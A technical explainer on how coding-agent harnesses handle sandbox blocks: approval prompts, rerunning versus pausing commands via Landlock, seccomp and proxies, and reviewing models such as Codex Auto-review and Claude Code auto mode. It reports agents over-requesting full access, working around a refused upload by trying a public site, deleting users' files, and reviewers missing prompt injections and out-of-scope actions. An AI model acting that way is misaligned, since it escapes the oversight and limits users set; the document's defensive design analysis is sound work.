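| Blocked operation | Write to `/home/alice/.npm` | Sandbox record |
| Access requested | Write to `/home/alice/.npm` and everything inside it, for this run | Calculated by the harness |
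| Sandbox | Stays on | Harness |
| Agent's reason | "npm needs its cache to install the project's packages." | Written by the model, unverified |

The "Sandbox" row shows the user that this is a narrow grant. For full escalation, it should show that the command will run without a sandbox, and the access row should list more than the cache folder. If the prompt also offers a longer approval, it has to show what that approval would cover. Claude Code leaves out the lasting options when it can't display everything they would allow.

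### Cursor's messages about blocked commands

The model can make a sensible request only if it understands why the command failed. *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, by Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland, describes how Cursor had to teach its agents this. The team first rewrote the shell tool's description to explain the limits on files, Git and the network, and how to request more access. The developers ran a few common tasks by hand, looked for unexpected behaviour, adjusted the wording and ran the tasks again.

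They then used Cursor Bench, the company's internal benchmark, to compare agents with and without the sandbox. The sandboxed agents often repeated a blocked command without changing its permissions. Under the same policy, the sandbox would normally block the command again, so these retries achieved nothing.

Cursor changed the command results to include the sandbox constraint that caused the failure and, in certain cases, a recommendation to request more permissions. Betts and colleagues report that agents then recovered far more gracefully and that benchmark performance improved significantly. They give no figures and don't report testing the two additions separately, so naming the constraint may account for most of the improvement.

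The later complaint about Cursor agents requesting full access on the first attempt suggests that the recommendation could cause trouble. In *Agent preemptively uses required_permissions*, a user running version 3.5.17 in May 2026 had let sandboxed commands read `~/.m2`, a folder of Java packages. Early in a long session, the agent inspected those packages in the sandbox without a prompt. After using broader permissions for `mvn`, a Java build tool, it began requesting `all` just to read the same folder.

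The user reran one of the commands in the sandbox, and the file read worked. The command returned 1 only because a search found no match, a result that early versions of Codex wrongly treated as a block. According to the support reply, the problem came from Cursor's standing suggestion to request `all`, which could make even a failed search look like a reason to leave the sandbox.

The model may instead have copied its own earlier `mvn` requests, which the user's account doesn't rule out. Starting a new chat, one of the suggested workarounds, would remove both the repeated messages and those earlier requests, so its success wouldn't show which was the cause. The other workaround was to add the commands to Cursor's list of commands that run automatically.

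Cursor users have also had the opposite problem. A reply in *Sandbox mode makes using cursor annoying* acknowledges that the agent didn't always retry with full permissions after the user accepted a blocked command, which was especially frustrating for `git push`.

With too little guidance, an agent may repeat a blocked command or give up. A general suggestion to escalate can prevent this, but it can also teach the agent to ask for far more access than it needs. It is probably better to attach advice only when there is evidence of a block, and to make the advice specific. After the npm cache failure, for example, the result could include a note that the sandbox blocked a write to `~/.npm`, with instructions for requesting access to that folder. A search with no matches would return its ordinary result, with no mention of permissions.

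## Rerunning the command or pausing it for an answer

After a reviewer approves a request, Gemini CLI and Codex run the command again. The first process has already failed, so the harness starts a new one in a sandbox with the added access, or with no sandbox. Alternatively, a separate process outside the sandbox, called a supervisor, can pause the command at the blocked operation while the reviewer decides. If the reviewer approves, the original process continues from that point.

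Rerunning is common partly because any harness that can start a command can start it again, on any operating system. Many sandboxes also fix their limits when the process starts. Landlock, for example, currently has no way to loosen the rules on a running process, so a wider policy requires starting a new process.

### What a blocked run leaves behind

Blocking an operation doesn't undo what the command did earlier, so rerunning the command can repeat those earlier steps. Suppose a script called `release.sh` first appends the line `1.4.0 released` to a log in the project, then uploads the program to a server. The sandbox allows the write and blocks the upload. The user approves the server, the harness runs the script again, and the script appends the line again before uploading. The log now lists two releases, but the server has received one. If the upload needs two servers and the sandbox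 blocks them one at a time, the script runs three times and the log gets three lines.

The duplicate is easy to miss because the last run succeeds. A script that raises the version number at the start would do more damage. The blocked run changes 1.4.0 to 1.4.1, and the rerun publishes 1.4.2. Other commands fail the second time for a new reason. For example, `mkdir build` creates a directory on the first run and fails on the rerun because the directory already exists. The model may then spend several steps investigating an error that the rerun caused.

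The simplest remedy is to use a command that gives the same result however often it runs. `release.sh` could append its line only after the upload succeeds, and `mkdir -p` succeeds even if the directory already exists. A model can often write its commands this way, but a harness can't tell from a script's name whether it is safe to repeat. `npm install` is mostly safe to repeat, since installing the same packages twice leaves one copy of each, but it may run their install scripts again.

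A harness can also take a snapshot of the project before the first run and restore it before the second. Git can do this with little overhead for the files it tracks, but those often don't include the folder of downloaded packages. Restoring a snapshot also removes any edits the user made in the meantime, and the user may well have made some if the prompt went unanswered for an hour.

A disposable file layer avoids that problem by keeping the command's changes separate from the start. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a Linux sandbox for agents that does this without administrator rights. Its supervisor intercepts the system calls that open, delete and rename files, and redirects writes to a separate copy. The command can read its own changes, but the real files stay as they were. When the command exits, the harness can merge the changes, discard them or keep them for inspection.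 With `release.sh`, it would discard the first run's layer, and the rerun would start with a clean log. Sandlock adds about 5 milliseconds to a command's startup, so a harness could use it for every command.

The harness should look for denials before it merges the layer, even if the command returned 0.

None of these remedies can undo what a command has already sent from the machine. If `release.sh` posts a message to an approved chat service before the upload, rerunning the script posts it again. Pausing is much better for such a command because the message goes out only once.

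### Runs and requests for `npm install`

In the invented `npm install` example, the sandbox blocks access to the package cache, the registry and the cloud credentials. The number of runs and requests depends on how the harness grants access. The table assumes that the user refuses any request for the credentials and that the installation then finishes without them.

| Method | Runs | Requests | Credentials |
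|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun with one narrow grant at a time | 3 | 2, or 3 if the model asks for the credentials | Protected |
| Rerun with full escalation after the first block | 2 | 1 | Exposed |
| Request the cache and registry together before starting | 1 | 1, or 2 if the model asks for the credentials | Protected |
| Pause at every block | 1 | 3 | Protected |

More generally, if a command needs *n* permissions and discovers each one only after the reviewer has approved the previous one, rerunning takes *n* + 1 runs and pausing takes one. Pausing saves computing time and avoids repeated effects, but the reviewer still has to decide on *n* requests. The time saved can be large for a slow command. A ten-minute build that hits its only block after nine minutes takes nineteen minutes with a rerun and ten with a pause, plus the wait for an answer in both cases.

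The first run can't reveal all the access the command needs, however carefully the harness records the run. When the sandbox blocks the cache, npm has not yet contacted the registry, and the install script isn't on the machine. Even if npm ignored the cache error and tried the registry, the harness could record those two needs but not what the install script needs, because the script arrives only after someone allows the download.

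A harness could instead let the command access everything once and record what it uses. In *Landlock supervise*, Salaün (2025) suggested a similar mode for drafting sandbox policies. This mode would record that the install script reads the credentials only by letting the script read them, so it is suitable only for code that the user already trusts. With npm, a safer option is `--ignore-scripts`, which downloads the packages without running their install scripts. The user or model can then read the scripts before running them with the network closed.

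A command can also keep access it no longer needs within a single run. Wang and Zheng point out that an installation needs the network but the tests that follow it usually shouldn't have it. Sandlock can notify the harness when a command starts a new program, and the harness can then withdraw network access for the rest of the run. Hostile code could disguise the test program's name, so Wang and Zheng treat the name only as a signal for when to tighten the limits.

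### Holding a connection at the proxy

A network proxy is the easiest place to pause a command. When npm needs a package, it sends the proxy a request to connect to `registry.npmjs.org` and waits for a reply. The proxy can delay that reply while the harness asks the user to approve the host. If the user agrees, the proxy connects and npm continues as though the server had been slow. If the user refuses, the proxy returns an error. Claude Code can hold commands this way for hosts outside its allowed list.

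This requires no change to the kernel, because the proxy is an ordinary program. It also delays only the connection in question and whatever depends on it.

However, many programs stop waiting for a server after a set time, and some then try again. A user who has been away may find a prompt for a connection that npm abandoned half an hour ago, and approving it will not resume the installation. The harness should either withdraw the prompt when the program disconnects or make clear that the approval will apply to a new attempt. It also needs to group repeated attempts, as Codex does, or a program that keeps retrying could fill the screen with prompts.

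### Holding a system call with seccomp

Seccomp notifications can pause other operations, including file access. The supervisor can refuse the paused call, let the kernel carry it out, or perform the operation itself and return the result. Letting the kernel carry it out is risky because the command could change an argument after the supervisor checks it.

Sandlock avoids this for network connections by performing them itself:

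1. The command calls `connect`, and the kernel pauses it and notifies the supervisor.
2. The supervisor copies the destination address from the command's memory and confirms that the call is still waiting.
3. It checks its own copy of the address against the policy.
4. If the policy allows the address, the supervisor duplicates the command's socket, the object that represents its end of the connection, and connects it using the copied address.
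5. It returns the result, and the command continues with a connected socket.

The command can change the original address after step 2, but nothing reads that address again. A harness could ask a person between steps 3 and 4.

This approach is harder to apply to files. Tingmao Wang, a Microsoft engineer who has contributed to Landlock, expected a correct version to be "extremely complex". The supervisor would have to handle many file-related system calls and open files on the command's behalf, which would also slow everything down. Wang proposed adding the pause to Landlock instead, since it already works out which file a call refers to and whether the rules allow it.

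### The Landlock "supervise" proposal

*Landlock supervise* (Wang, 2025) is a set of nine experimental patches sent to the Linux kernel mailing lists in March 2025. When a supervised sandbox would deny a file operation, the patched kernel pauses the process and sends a description of the request to the supervisor, which allows or refuses it. One intended use is a "protected" mode for a terminal or an editor such as VS Code, which would start with access to the current directory and let the developer approve other places with a click. Wang cited malware that steals secrets from developers after someone persuades them to build and run a project.

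In the demonstration, a user runs `ls /` in a sandboxed shell. A prompt shows the process, its program file and the directory it is trying to read. The user types `y`, and the same `ls` process prints the listing. The user then tries to append text to `/etc/profile`, a file of shell settings, and answers `n` to the prompt. The shell prints "Permission denied", just as it would without a supervisor. Wang also planned to prompt the user about network access when a program first tries to connect, but had not built that part.

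The demonstration left out one prompt, a spurious request to create `/etc/profile`, which already existed. According to *Creating supervisor events for filesystem operations* (Wang, 2025), this can happen when a program opens a file with the option to create it if it is missing, and the kernel doesn't have the file's name in its cache. A user who saw the request would have to decide whether to allow the program to create a file when it was really opening an existing one.

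Approval wouldn't help with some other requests. If a second sandbox layer without a supervisor also forbids the access, the operation will fail whatever the user answers, so Wang's code refuses the request immediately without a prompt. It did not yet do the same when ordinary file permissions would also block the access.

#### A prompt that locks a directory

Wang found a more serious problem while testing. When a program creates or deletes a file, the kernel locks the parent directory before Landlock checks the request. If Landlock then waits for a person, the directory stays locked and no other process can access it, even outside the sandbox. A sandboxed command that tried to create a file in `/tmp` could block every program that uses `/tmp` until the user answered, which Wang called "clearly unacceptable".

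One possible fix was to ask for permission before taking the lock. In *Landlock supervise*, Goldstein (2025) was already planning to add fanotify permission checks at that point. Fanotify is a Linux interface that reports file activity and can pause some operations until it receives an answer. Wang proposed adding Landlock checks beside the fanotify ones.

Salaün (2025), in *Landlock supervise*, doubted that this would work for every kind of access and suggested leaving the locked section altogether:

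1. Landlock finds that the rules forbid the operation and records a request for the supervisor.
2. It ends the system call with an internal code that tells the kernel to restart it later. This releases the lock.
3. The process waits before returning to its own code.
4. The supervisor changes the sandbox's rules if the reviewer approves.
5. The kernel restarts the system call and checks it against the current rules, without sending a second request.

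The supervisor has to add a rule rather than approve the original call in step 4, because the file or path might change before the call restarts. But Landlock's rules were designed not to change once in force. In a reply to the patch that contained the locking problem, Salaün (2025) wanted to keep the rules fixed as far as possible but didn't see how the supervisor could work in practice without an exception.

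A direct answer could permit only one operation, while a new rule, like any other grant, covers every process in the sandbox until the supervisor removes it. But a rule for the whole cache folder saves the supervisor from answering separately for each of the hundreds of files that npm may create.

#### Choosing an interface

Much of the discussion concerned whether Landlock should reuse fanotify to deliver requests. In *Landlock supervise*, Kara (2025) objected that fanotify watches files and directories, whereas a sandbox supervisor needs to watch particular processes and work for ordinary users. Kara also saw no sensible way to extend fanotify to networking. Salaün had reached a similar view after reading Wang's code and supported a separate Landlock interface.

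Wang raised the question again in a February 2026 proposal, which added an extension of seccomp notifications as another option. Justin Suess, who reviewed it, considered fanotify technically more workable than seccomp but still awkward, and preferred a dedicated interface with some shared internal code. A seccomp notification may not contain enough information to explain what Landlock denied. A pause for approval would also make a program wait even if it was making a connection in non-blocking mode, which tells the kernel not to make it wait. Suess asked what should happen in that case.

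### Earlier prompts in TOMOYO and AppArmor

Handa (2025) replied to Wang in *Landlock supervise* that TOMOYO, another Linux security module, already had the kind of feature Wang had thought was new. TOMOYO limits what programs may do across a whole system, and its program `tomoyo-queryd` lets an administrator answer policy violations as they happen. Handa had added it for software updates, which often change the files a program needs. Turning off enforcement during an update would have left the machine exposed.

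TOMOYO Linux's *How do I enforce policy?* includes a recorded session in which the startup script for the printing service tries to run `/bin/sleep`, which only waits. The kernel holds the attempt, and the administrator adds permission to the policy. Twenty seconds later, TOMOYO prompts the administrator to decide whether to create a separate set of rules for `sleep`. Three seconds after that, `sleep` requests permission to read a file of language settings. Running one of the simplest programs on the system took three decisions, and each request appeared only after the administrator had approved the previous one.

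Ubuntu introduced its own prompts during the development of version 24.10, building them on AppArmor, the security module it uses to confine applications. In the *Landlock supervise* exchange with Handa (2025), Wang noted that this work was not part of the main Linux kernel and might depend on Snap, Ubuntu's application packaging system. A dependence on Snap would make the prompts less useful to a coding agent, which mostly runs programs that don't come as Snap packages.

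#### When the supervisor itself gets stuck

Handa's main concern was deadlock, in which two processes each wait for the other. A supervisor might need to open a file or start a program to display its prompt. If that action also required approval, the supervisor would wait for an answer that only it could give. Handa thought graphical prompts were especially risky because they tend to involve several threads or processes and unexpected system calls. For this reason, `tomoyo-queryd` runs as a single process with one thread.

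Wang (2026) answered almost a year later in *Landlock supervise*. A Landlock supervisor controls only processes below it in a tree, so if Landlock blocks the supervisor, a different supervisor higher up has to respond. A loop could still form if a process became its own supervisor, so Wang proposed forbidding that. Suess pointed out that this may be hard to enforce, because programs can pass the relevant handles to one another and a supervisor could accidentally end up inside its own sandbox.

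Neither of them had a solution for loops that involve another security module. For example, TOMOYO could pause the supervisor until another process answers, while that process is waiting for the supervisor. Wang considered this unlikely and suggested killing the supervisor by hand. The kernel would then refuse the pending request, and the stalled process could continue. The same should happen if the supervisor crashes, which is a sensible default because the command neither gains access nor stays frozen.

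### What Linux supports so far

Wang and Salaün split the Landlock work into three stages. The first is a "quiet" flag, which stops Landlock from logging selected denials and could later suppress requests to a supervisor in the same way. The second is rules that can change while a sandbox is running. Each sandbox would have a fixed set of rules and a changeable set, and an access could go ahead if either set allowed it. The supervisor could add or remove several rules and apply the changes together. The third is notifying the supervisor of denials.

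In the February 2026 proposal, Wang considered building the notifications before the changeable rules. The supervisor would then learn about each denial but would have to restart the sandbox to grant anything. An agent would, in effect, still rerun the command, but with better evidence of what access to request.

Only the first stage, the quiet flag, had entered the kernel by October 2026, and it doesn't let anyone approve access. Salaün (2026) submitted it on 19 June in *Landlock update for v7.2-rc1*, and Torvalds (2026) merged it the same day.

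Wang meanwhile wrote libturnstile, a library that works on existing kernels. *Libturnstile* (Wang, 2026), a talk for the Linux Security Summit in Prague on 8 October, presents it alongside the Landlock work as a route to interactive sandboxing without administrator rights. The library combines seccomp notifications with bind mounts, the mechanism behind bubblewrap's file limits. Bind mounts can enforce a limit but can't pause a command for an answer, so it makes sense to pair them with notifications, which can pause a command but are a poor way to enforce a limit. According to its abstract, the talk will demonstrate the library with a configuration file and user prompts, and discuss limitations and performance. A harness developer who wants to pause file access on Linux today would probably start with libturnstile, though reruns remain simpler.

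### Timeouts and stalled commands

A paused command needs a rule for when nobody answers. Wang's 2025 code had no time limit, so the process waited until it was killed or the supervisor replied. Handa's original kernel code in *TOMOYO* gave the administrator ten seconds to answer, then refused the request. It refused immediately if no supervisor was running. Any message from the supervisor restarted the ten seconds for every waiting request, so an active supervisor could keep requests open much longer. TOMOYO's guide therefore warns administrators not to log out while `tomoyo-queryd` is running, because pending requests "may otherwise sleep forever".

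Ten seconds is short for someone who has to read a path and work out why npm needs it. During a longer pause, however, the command may be holding a lock on a package database or an open connection that the other end will soon close. Many harnesses also stop a command that exceeds a time limit, so they would need to exclude the time spent waiting for approval.

A harness can combine the two methods. It pauses the command for a minute or two and then refuses the operation, which gives the command an ordinary error. The request stays open, and if the user approves it later, the harness reruns the command with the added access. The user can then take hours to answer without leaving a process frozen. However, the rerun brings back the problem of partial effects.

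### Keeping the program from altering the prompt

While a program is paused for an answer, its other threads keep running, and it may share a terminal with the prompt. It could print over the request so that `/home/alice/.ssh` appears to be `/home/alice/.npm`. It might also receive the user's answer to the prompt, or a `y` intended for the program could count as approval.

*Enhance the sandboxer example to support landlock-supervise* (Wang, 2025) addresses these risks in the demonstration program. The sandboxed command's ordinary input and output pass through the supervisor instead of connecting directly to the terminal, and the supervisor stops relaying text while a prompt is open. Before showing a prompt, the supervisor sends the command any text the user has already typed, so that old input isn't treated as a decision. It also automatically refuses requests to open `/dev/tty`, which would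 give the command another way to reach the terminal.

Wang did not claim that the program was ready for real use, and its code has at least one gap. The program prints file names and process names exactly as it receives them. The sandboxed command can choose both, and a name containing terminal control codes could move the cursor and rewrite part of the prompt. A harness should display these codes as visible text. Showing the prompt in a separate window that the command can't draw in would be safer still.

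Rerunning reduces the danger because the command has usually exited before the prompt appears. The harness still has to stop any background processes the command left behind.

### When to use each method

| Situation | Better method | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A short command that is safe to repeat, such as most tests | Rerun | It is simple and works on every system |
| A command that appends to local files before the block | Pause, or rerun after discarding the file changes | A plain rerun would add the record twice |
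| A command that has already sent a message or changed a remote service | Pause | No local snapshot can undo the first attempt |
| A long build that reaches a block near the end | Pause | A rerun repeats the earlier work |
| A connection to a new host | Pause at the proxy, with a time limit | The proxy can hold the connection without kernel changes |
| A blocked file on Linux | Usually rerun; pause with a library such as libturnstile if repeating is costly | Landlock can't yet ask a supervisor |
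| A reviewer who may be away for hours | Rerun | No process has to stay frozen |
| A request for full escalation | Rerun | The running process generally can't leave its sandbox |

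## Choosing who answers: a person, a fixed rule or a reviewing model

Whether the harness reruns a blocked command or holds it, the user can decide whether to grant more access, a fixed rule can refuse every request and leave the agent to adapt, or a separate model can review the request. OpenAI's Codex has a setting, `approvals_reviewer`, that sends requests to the user by default but can send them to a reviewing agent instead.

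### The user decides

The user may know things that appear nowhere in the conversation. Suppose someone asks an agent to delete old test results for a range of tickets, and some of the results belong to a colleague who still needs them. The instruction doesn't mention ownership, so a reviewing model has little reason to refuse, but the user might recognise the colleague's name.

In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested agents on tasks of this kind. The agents attempted 143 actions outside the intended limits. In 132 cases, neither the user's request nor the earlier command output contained the rule that the action broke. The benchmark omits such rules on purpose, so the share is probably lower in ordinary work. But when a rule is missing, a person is often the only source for it.

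OpenAI recommends asking the user as the starting point for most tasks. Anthropic, which has made its reviewing model the default in Claude Code, still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

All of this assumes that the user reads the request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts, probably some of them by reflex. An agent working overnight can also stop at its first request and wait until morning because the user is asleep.

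### A rule refuses every request

A rule that always refuses requests for more access takes almost no compute to run, and no argument can change the result. It also lets the agent keep working when nobody is there to answer.

In *Disable permissions ask in sandbox*, a post on Cursor's forum, Hedi_Ghediri asked that a command simply fail when it hits a sandbox limit, leaving the agent to deal with the failure. The user ran Cursor's command-line agent in a sandbox whose limits already suited the work, but kept getting prompts for Python commands and shell scripts. Cursor could skip the prompts for commands on an allowlist, but the user had chosen a sandbox to avoid maintaining such a list.

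Cursor's staff replied that the interactive interface had no such option. The closest alternative was headless mode, which runs the agent without that interface. With the sandbox on, sandboxed commands run automatically, and Cursor silently denies any other command that isn't on the allowlist. The agent sees the failure and can try something different.

Codex's `never` policy has a similar effect. Claude Code's version, `dontAsk`, denies anything that would otherwise prompt the user, although a mod (an add-on the user has installed) can still approve some calls. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends `dontAsk` for scripts and for automated builds and tests.

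Refusing every request works well if the policy already allows what the job needs. In the invented `npm install` example, the agent could respond to the first block by moving the package cache into the project, but it couldn't get around the closed network, so the installation would still fail. The most useful thing it could do is report that it needs `registry.npmjs.org`, so someone can allow the host before the next run.

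### How Auto-review handles a request

OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex in April 2026. It replaces the person who answers the prompt and leaves the sandbox's limits as they were. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the process:

1. The main agent works inside the sandbox. Commands that the policy allows run without review.
2. The agent asks to cross the boundary, for example to run a command outside the sandbox, reach a blocked host or edit a file outside the writable folders.
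3. Codex sends the request to the reviewer, a second Codex agent whose only job is to decide whether the action should run. The reviewer receives the exact request and a compact transcript, which typically includes the user's messages, the main agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls with their outputs. It doesn't receive the main agent's hidden reasoning. It can make read-only checks to fill in missing context, but rarely does.
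4. The reviewer returns a decision and a rationale.
5. If the reviewer approves, the action runs. If it refuses, Codex passes the rationale to the main agent, which must find a materially safer route or stop and ask the user.

Auto-review is meant to refuse actions such as sending secrets to untrusted destinations, searching for credentials, broadly weakening security settings, and causing irreversible damage. It also considers what the user asked for, so it can approve a risky action the user explicitly requested.

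*Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, found that the reviewer has to answer in a strict format and that Codex refuses the request if the answer is malformed or late. But Codex distinguishes a timeout from a real refusal, and tells the main agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action is unsafe.

Codex ends the agent's turn (its work since the user's last message) after three refusals in a row, or after ten within the last 50 reviews of that turn. Any other result resets the count of consecutive refusals, so the second limit stops an agent that is refused often but gets some requests approved in between.

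The user can pick one of the reviewer's recent refusals from a list and approve that exact action for one retry. The retry still goes through Auto-review. The reviewer is told that the user approved the action, but it can refuse again if its policy doesn't allow users to override that kind of refusal.

### What OpenAI's figures measure

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate Auto-review's workload with a snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use:

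| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Went to Auto-review | 720 |
| Approved | 713 |
| Refused, and the agent continued by a safer route | 4 |
| Refused, and the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

Auto-review interrupted the user for only three of the 720 requests, whereas manual approval would have done so for all of them. These figures depend on the work and the sandbox's policy, so a team with a stricter sandbox can expect more requests.

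In a separate measurement, Auto-review approved 99.1% of escalated actions. OpenAI rightly lists this under usability, because the figure doesn't show which requests were dangerous. If five requests in 1,000 are dangerous, a reviewer that refuses those five and four harmless ones has the same 99.1% approval rate as one that approves all five and refuses nine harmless ones. A reviewer that approved everything would score higher than either. OpenAI also measured the rate against requests that users had approved, so it mainly shows how rarely Auto-review blocks work that people allowed.

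Safety needs a different measure, such as recall, the share of dangerous actions the reviewer refuses. Auto-review's recall was 90.3% on synthetic cases of overeagerness, in which the agent goes further than the user wanted by transferring data, weakening security or doing something irreversible. On synthetic prompt injections aimed at running an attacker's code, stealing secrets or uploading data, recall was 99.3%. Including destructive deletions and data tampering lowers the prompt injection figure to 90.2%, although OpenAI considers most of the additional misses too minor to block.

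Auto-review missed 9.7% of overeager actions in synthetic tests, but its miss rate in real use may be different. OpenAI used synthetic cases because its internal traffic contained too few dangerous ones, and the company chose what went into the tests. Real cases may be subtler or include a different mix of deletions, uploads and security changes. Attackers can also change their methods after a test is finished.

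Even if the miss rate is correct, the number of harmful approvals also depends on how often agents make dangerous requests, which the synthetic tests don't measure. At 90.3% recall, ten dangerous requests would lead to about one wrongful approval, and 1,000 to about 97.

### How Anthropic's auto mode works

Auto-review deals only with requests to cross a boundary. Claude Code's auto mode also works without a sandbox, so many more actions can reach its reviewing model, the classifier. Anthropic described the following order in March 2026:

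1. The user's saved rules settle any action they match, except that auto mode ignores rules broad enough to let almost any code run.
2. Tools that can't change anything, such as file search, run without review. So do edits to files inside the project.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and file operations outside the project.
4. The classifier first gives a quick yes or no without reasoning, under instructions to err towards blocking. If it doesn't flag the action, the action runs.
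5. If it does, the classifier examines the same material again and reasons through it before deciding.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that they can't influence the classifier's decision, and removes tool outputs because they are where hostile instructions usually appear. A separate check screens the outputs before the main agent reads them and adds a warning if one looks like an attack. The classifier did worse on overeager actions when Anthropic also gave it the explanations and outputs.

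If the user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job `abc123`, the classifier can't tell without outputs whether the agent found that ID in a search or made it up. Auto-review does receive outputs. Yang and colleagues compared the two approaches using ten model settings and requests that stated whose jobs the agent could cancel. The reviewers approved 60% of the cancellations that broke the rule when they didn't see outputs, and 4% when they did. Anthropic removes outputs because an attacker could plant text in them, and Yang and colleagues didn't test that case.

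Anthropic published error rates for each stage:

| | Harmless real actions blocked | Real overeager actions missed | Synthetic data theft missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 10,000 | 52 | 1,000 |
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage makes auto mode much less annoying by cutting wrongful blocks from about 850 to about 40 in 10,000, but it also clears some dangerous actions that the first stage had caught.

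The 17% is more informative than a synthetic result because the 52 actions came from real sessions at Anthropic. Such actions are hard to collect because an employee has to refuse them or someone has to flag them afterwards, so the set omits any that nobody noticed. With so few cases, sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had turned off all prompts, and arguably a step back for those who carefully check every action.

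### Later results for auto mode

Anthropic published new results in August 2026, alongside the change of default. In one study, 1,053 paid testers each saw a permission prompt containing a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89%. The testers were working in an unfamiliar environment with nothing of their own at stake, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work, but it is hard to explain such a large gap by that alone.

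Apollo Research, an AI safety company, also attacked the classifier with synthetic cases. Anthropic then gave the classifier more context, including whether a repository is public and whether it contains unsaved work. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across the attacks Anthropic had seen and a set Apollo had held back. Anthropic warns against reading 7% as the miss rate on real traffic, since Apollo designed the attacks to find failures.

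A third test, which Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, compared products. None of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review. Even with permission checks turned off, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so most of the difference comes from the models doing the work rather than Anthropic's reviewer. The more useful comparison is within Codex, where the success rate was 19.03% with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review. OpenAI updated Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published these results.

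### Requests that leave the limits unstated

Yang and colleagues offer the best independent check on both products. They ran Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs and cleaning up branches, and recorded what each product's reviewer allowed. All the requests were benign. They set Codex to seek approval for commands that changed anything, even inside the sandbox.

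The reviewers approved 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex. The researchers then added the missing limits to the requests, for example that the agent could delete only files owned by `alex`, and had the reviewers judge the same actions again:

| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved: original request | Out-of-scope actions approved: limits stated | Authorised actions blocked: original request | Authorised actions blocked: limits stated |
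|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Claude Code's 67% in the table and the earlier 54% come from the same 24 actions. Its classifier missed 13 of them (54%) the first time, 10 in another pass and 16 (67%) in a third, whereas a fixed rule wouldn't vary like this.

These rates are far above the companies' own, mainly because the reviewers never received the rules that made the actions wrong. A more capable reviewer can't reliably guess those rules either. Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better at detecting risk and understanding what the user wanted. But in this test, a stronger OpenAI model missed 82 of Codex's 84 out-of-scope actions, while the usual reviewer missed 77.

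Stating the limits in the request helped before any review took place. When the three agents repeated all 128 tasks with the limits stated, none proposed an out-of-scope action. However, those limits came from the benchmark's answer key, and users will rarely write such complete ones.

Some of Codex's remaining misses came from how its reviewer reached decisions. The reviewer rates both how well the user authorised an action and how risky the action is. In one run with the limits stated, it approved 16 of the 30 actions it had rated as poorly authorised and medium risk. A medium risk rating shouldn't be enough to override a limit the user has set.

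### What the agent learns from a refusal

An agent that receives only "Permission denied" may treat it as a technical fault and look for another way to do the same thing. A good programmer would often respond to an ordinary error this way, but doing so after a refusal can be harmful. Anthropic describes a session in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the second attempt and asked the user what to do.

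When the reviewer refuses a request, OpenAI's Codex gives the agent the reviewer's rationale and an instruction not to pursue the same outcome through a workaround or indirect execution. Claude Code also returns the reason, with an instruction to respect the boundary and look for a safer path. In OpenAI's internal use, Codex found an acceptable alternative after more than half of refusals.

Giving a reason for each refusal also makes mistaken refusals easier to recover from. If a reviewer blocks `npm install` and gives an unfamiliar registry as the reason, the agent can look for the registry's address in the project's configuration and ask the user about that host. Without a reason, the agent might abandon the installation or request much broader access.

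*Shall We Approve?* (2026) combines this kind of feedback with an undo step. When a command is blocked, the paper's harness tells the agent why and rolls back the command, so the next attempt doesn't start from half-finished changes.

Claude Code goes back to prompting the user instead of using the classifier after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the prompted action. The user can also manually approve a blocked action and retry it, without the second review that Codex carries out.

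When there was nobody to prompt, Claude Code originally ended the process at these limits. According to Anthropic, it now refuses the action and lets the agent continue. This avoids losing hours of work to a few mistaken blocks, but it also no longer shuts down an agent that keeps attempting something harmful. Codex ends the turn instead, which seems safer for unattended work.

### What a reviewer can't catch

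Auto-review evaluates only requests to cross the sandbox's boundary. If the project folder is writable, an agent can delete uncommitted work there without making a request. A model that hides its intentions could also act inside the sandbox, and OpenAI says Auto-review shouldn't be treated as protection against that.

With full access, commands have no boundary to cross, so nothing triggers a request for more access. In July 2026, OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux explained a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files. He said this happened most often when full access was on and both the sandbox and Auto-review were off (quoted in Willison, 2026). The model tried to set up a temporary directory and deleted the user's home directory by mistake.

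A correct approval can also allow more than the reviewer expected. If Auto-review lets `npm install` run outside the sandbox, any install script it runs gets the same access without a separate review.

Reviewing models also make mistakes. OpenAI's own testers got Auto-review to approve commands it should have refused, and the company doesn't expect such a system ever to provide firm guarantees.

### Combining the three

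Codex and Claude Code both apply fixed rules before they consult a model, and can still prompt the user for a decision. A team can therefore choose a different reviewer for each kind of request. For the JavaScript project, the policy could allow the npm registry from the start and deny access to cloud credentials. The model could review requests for unfamiliar hosts, and a rule could send every production release to a person.

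Limits that must always hold belong in the sandbox or in a rule. Auto mode treats an instruction such as "don't push" as a reason to block, but the classifier rereads the conversation each time, and Claude Code can lose the instruction when it shortens a long session. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for such limits. Auto mode's "hard denies", a category of actions that the classifier should never approve, are less dependable than their name suggests because the classifier must first recognise that an action belongs in the category.

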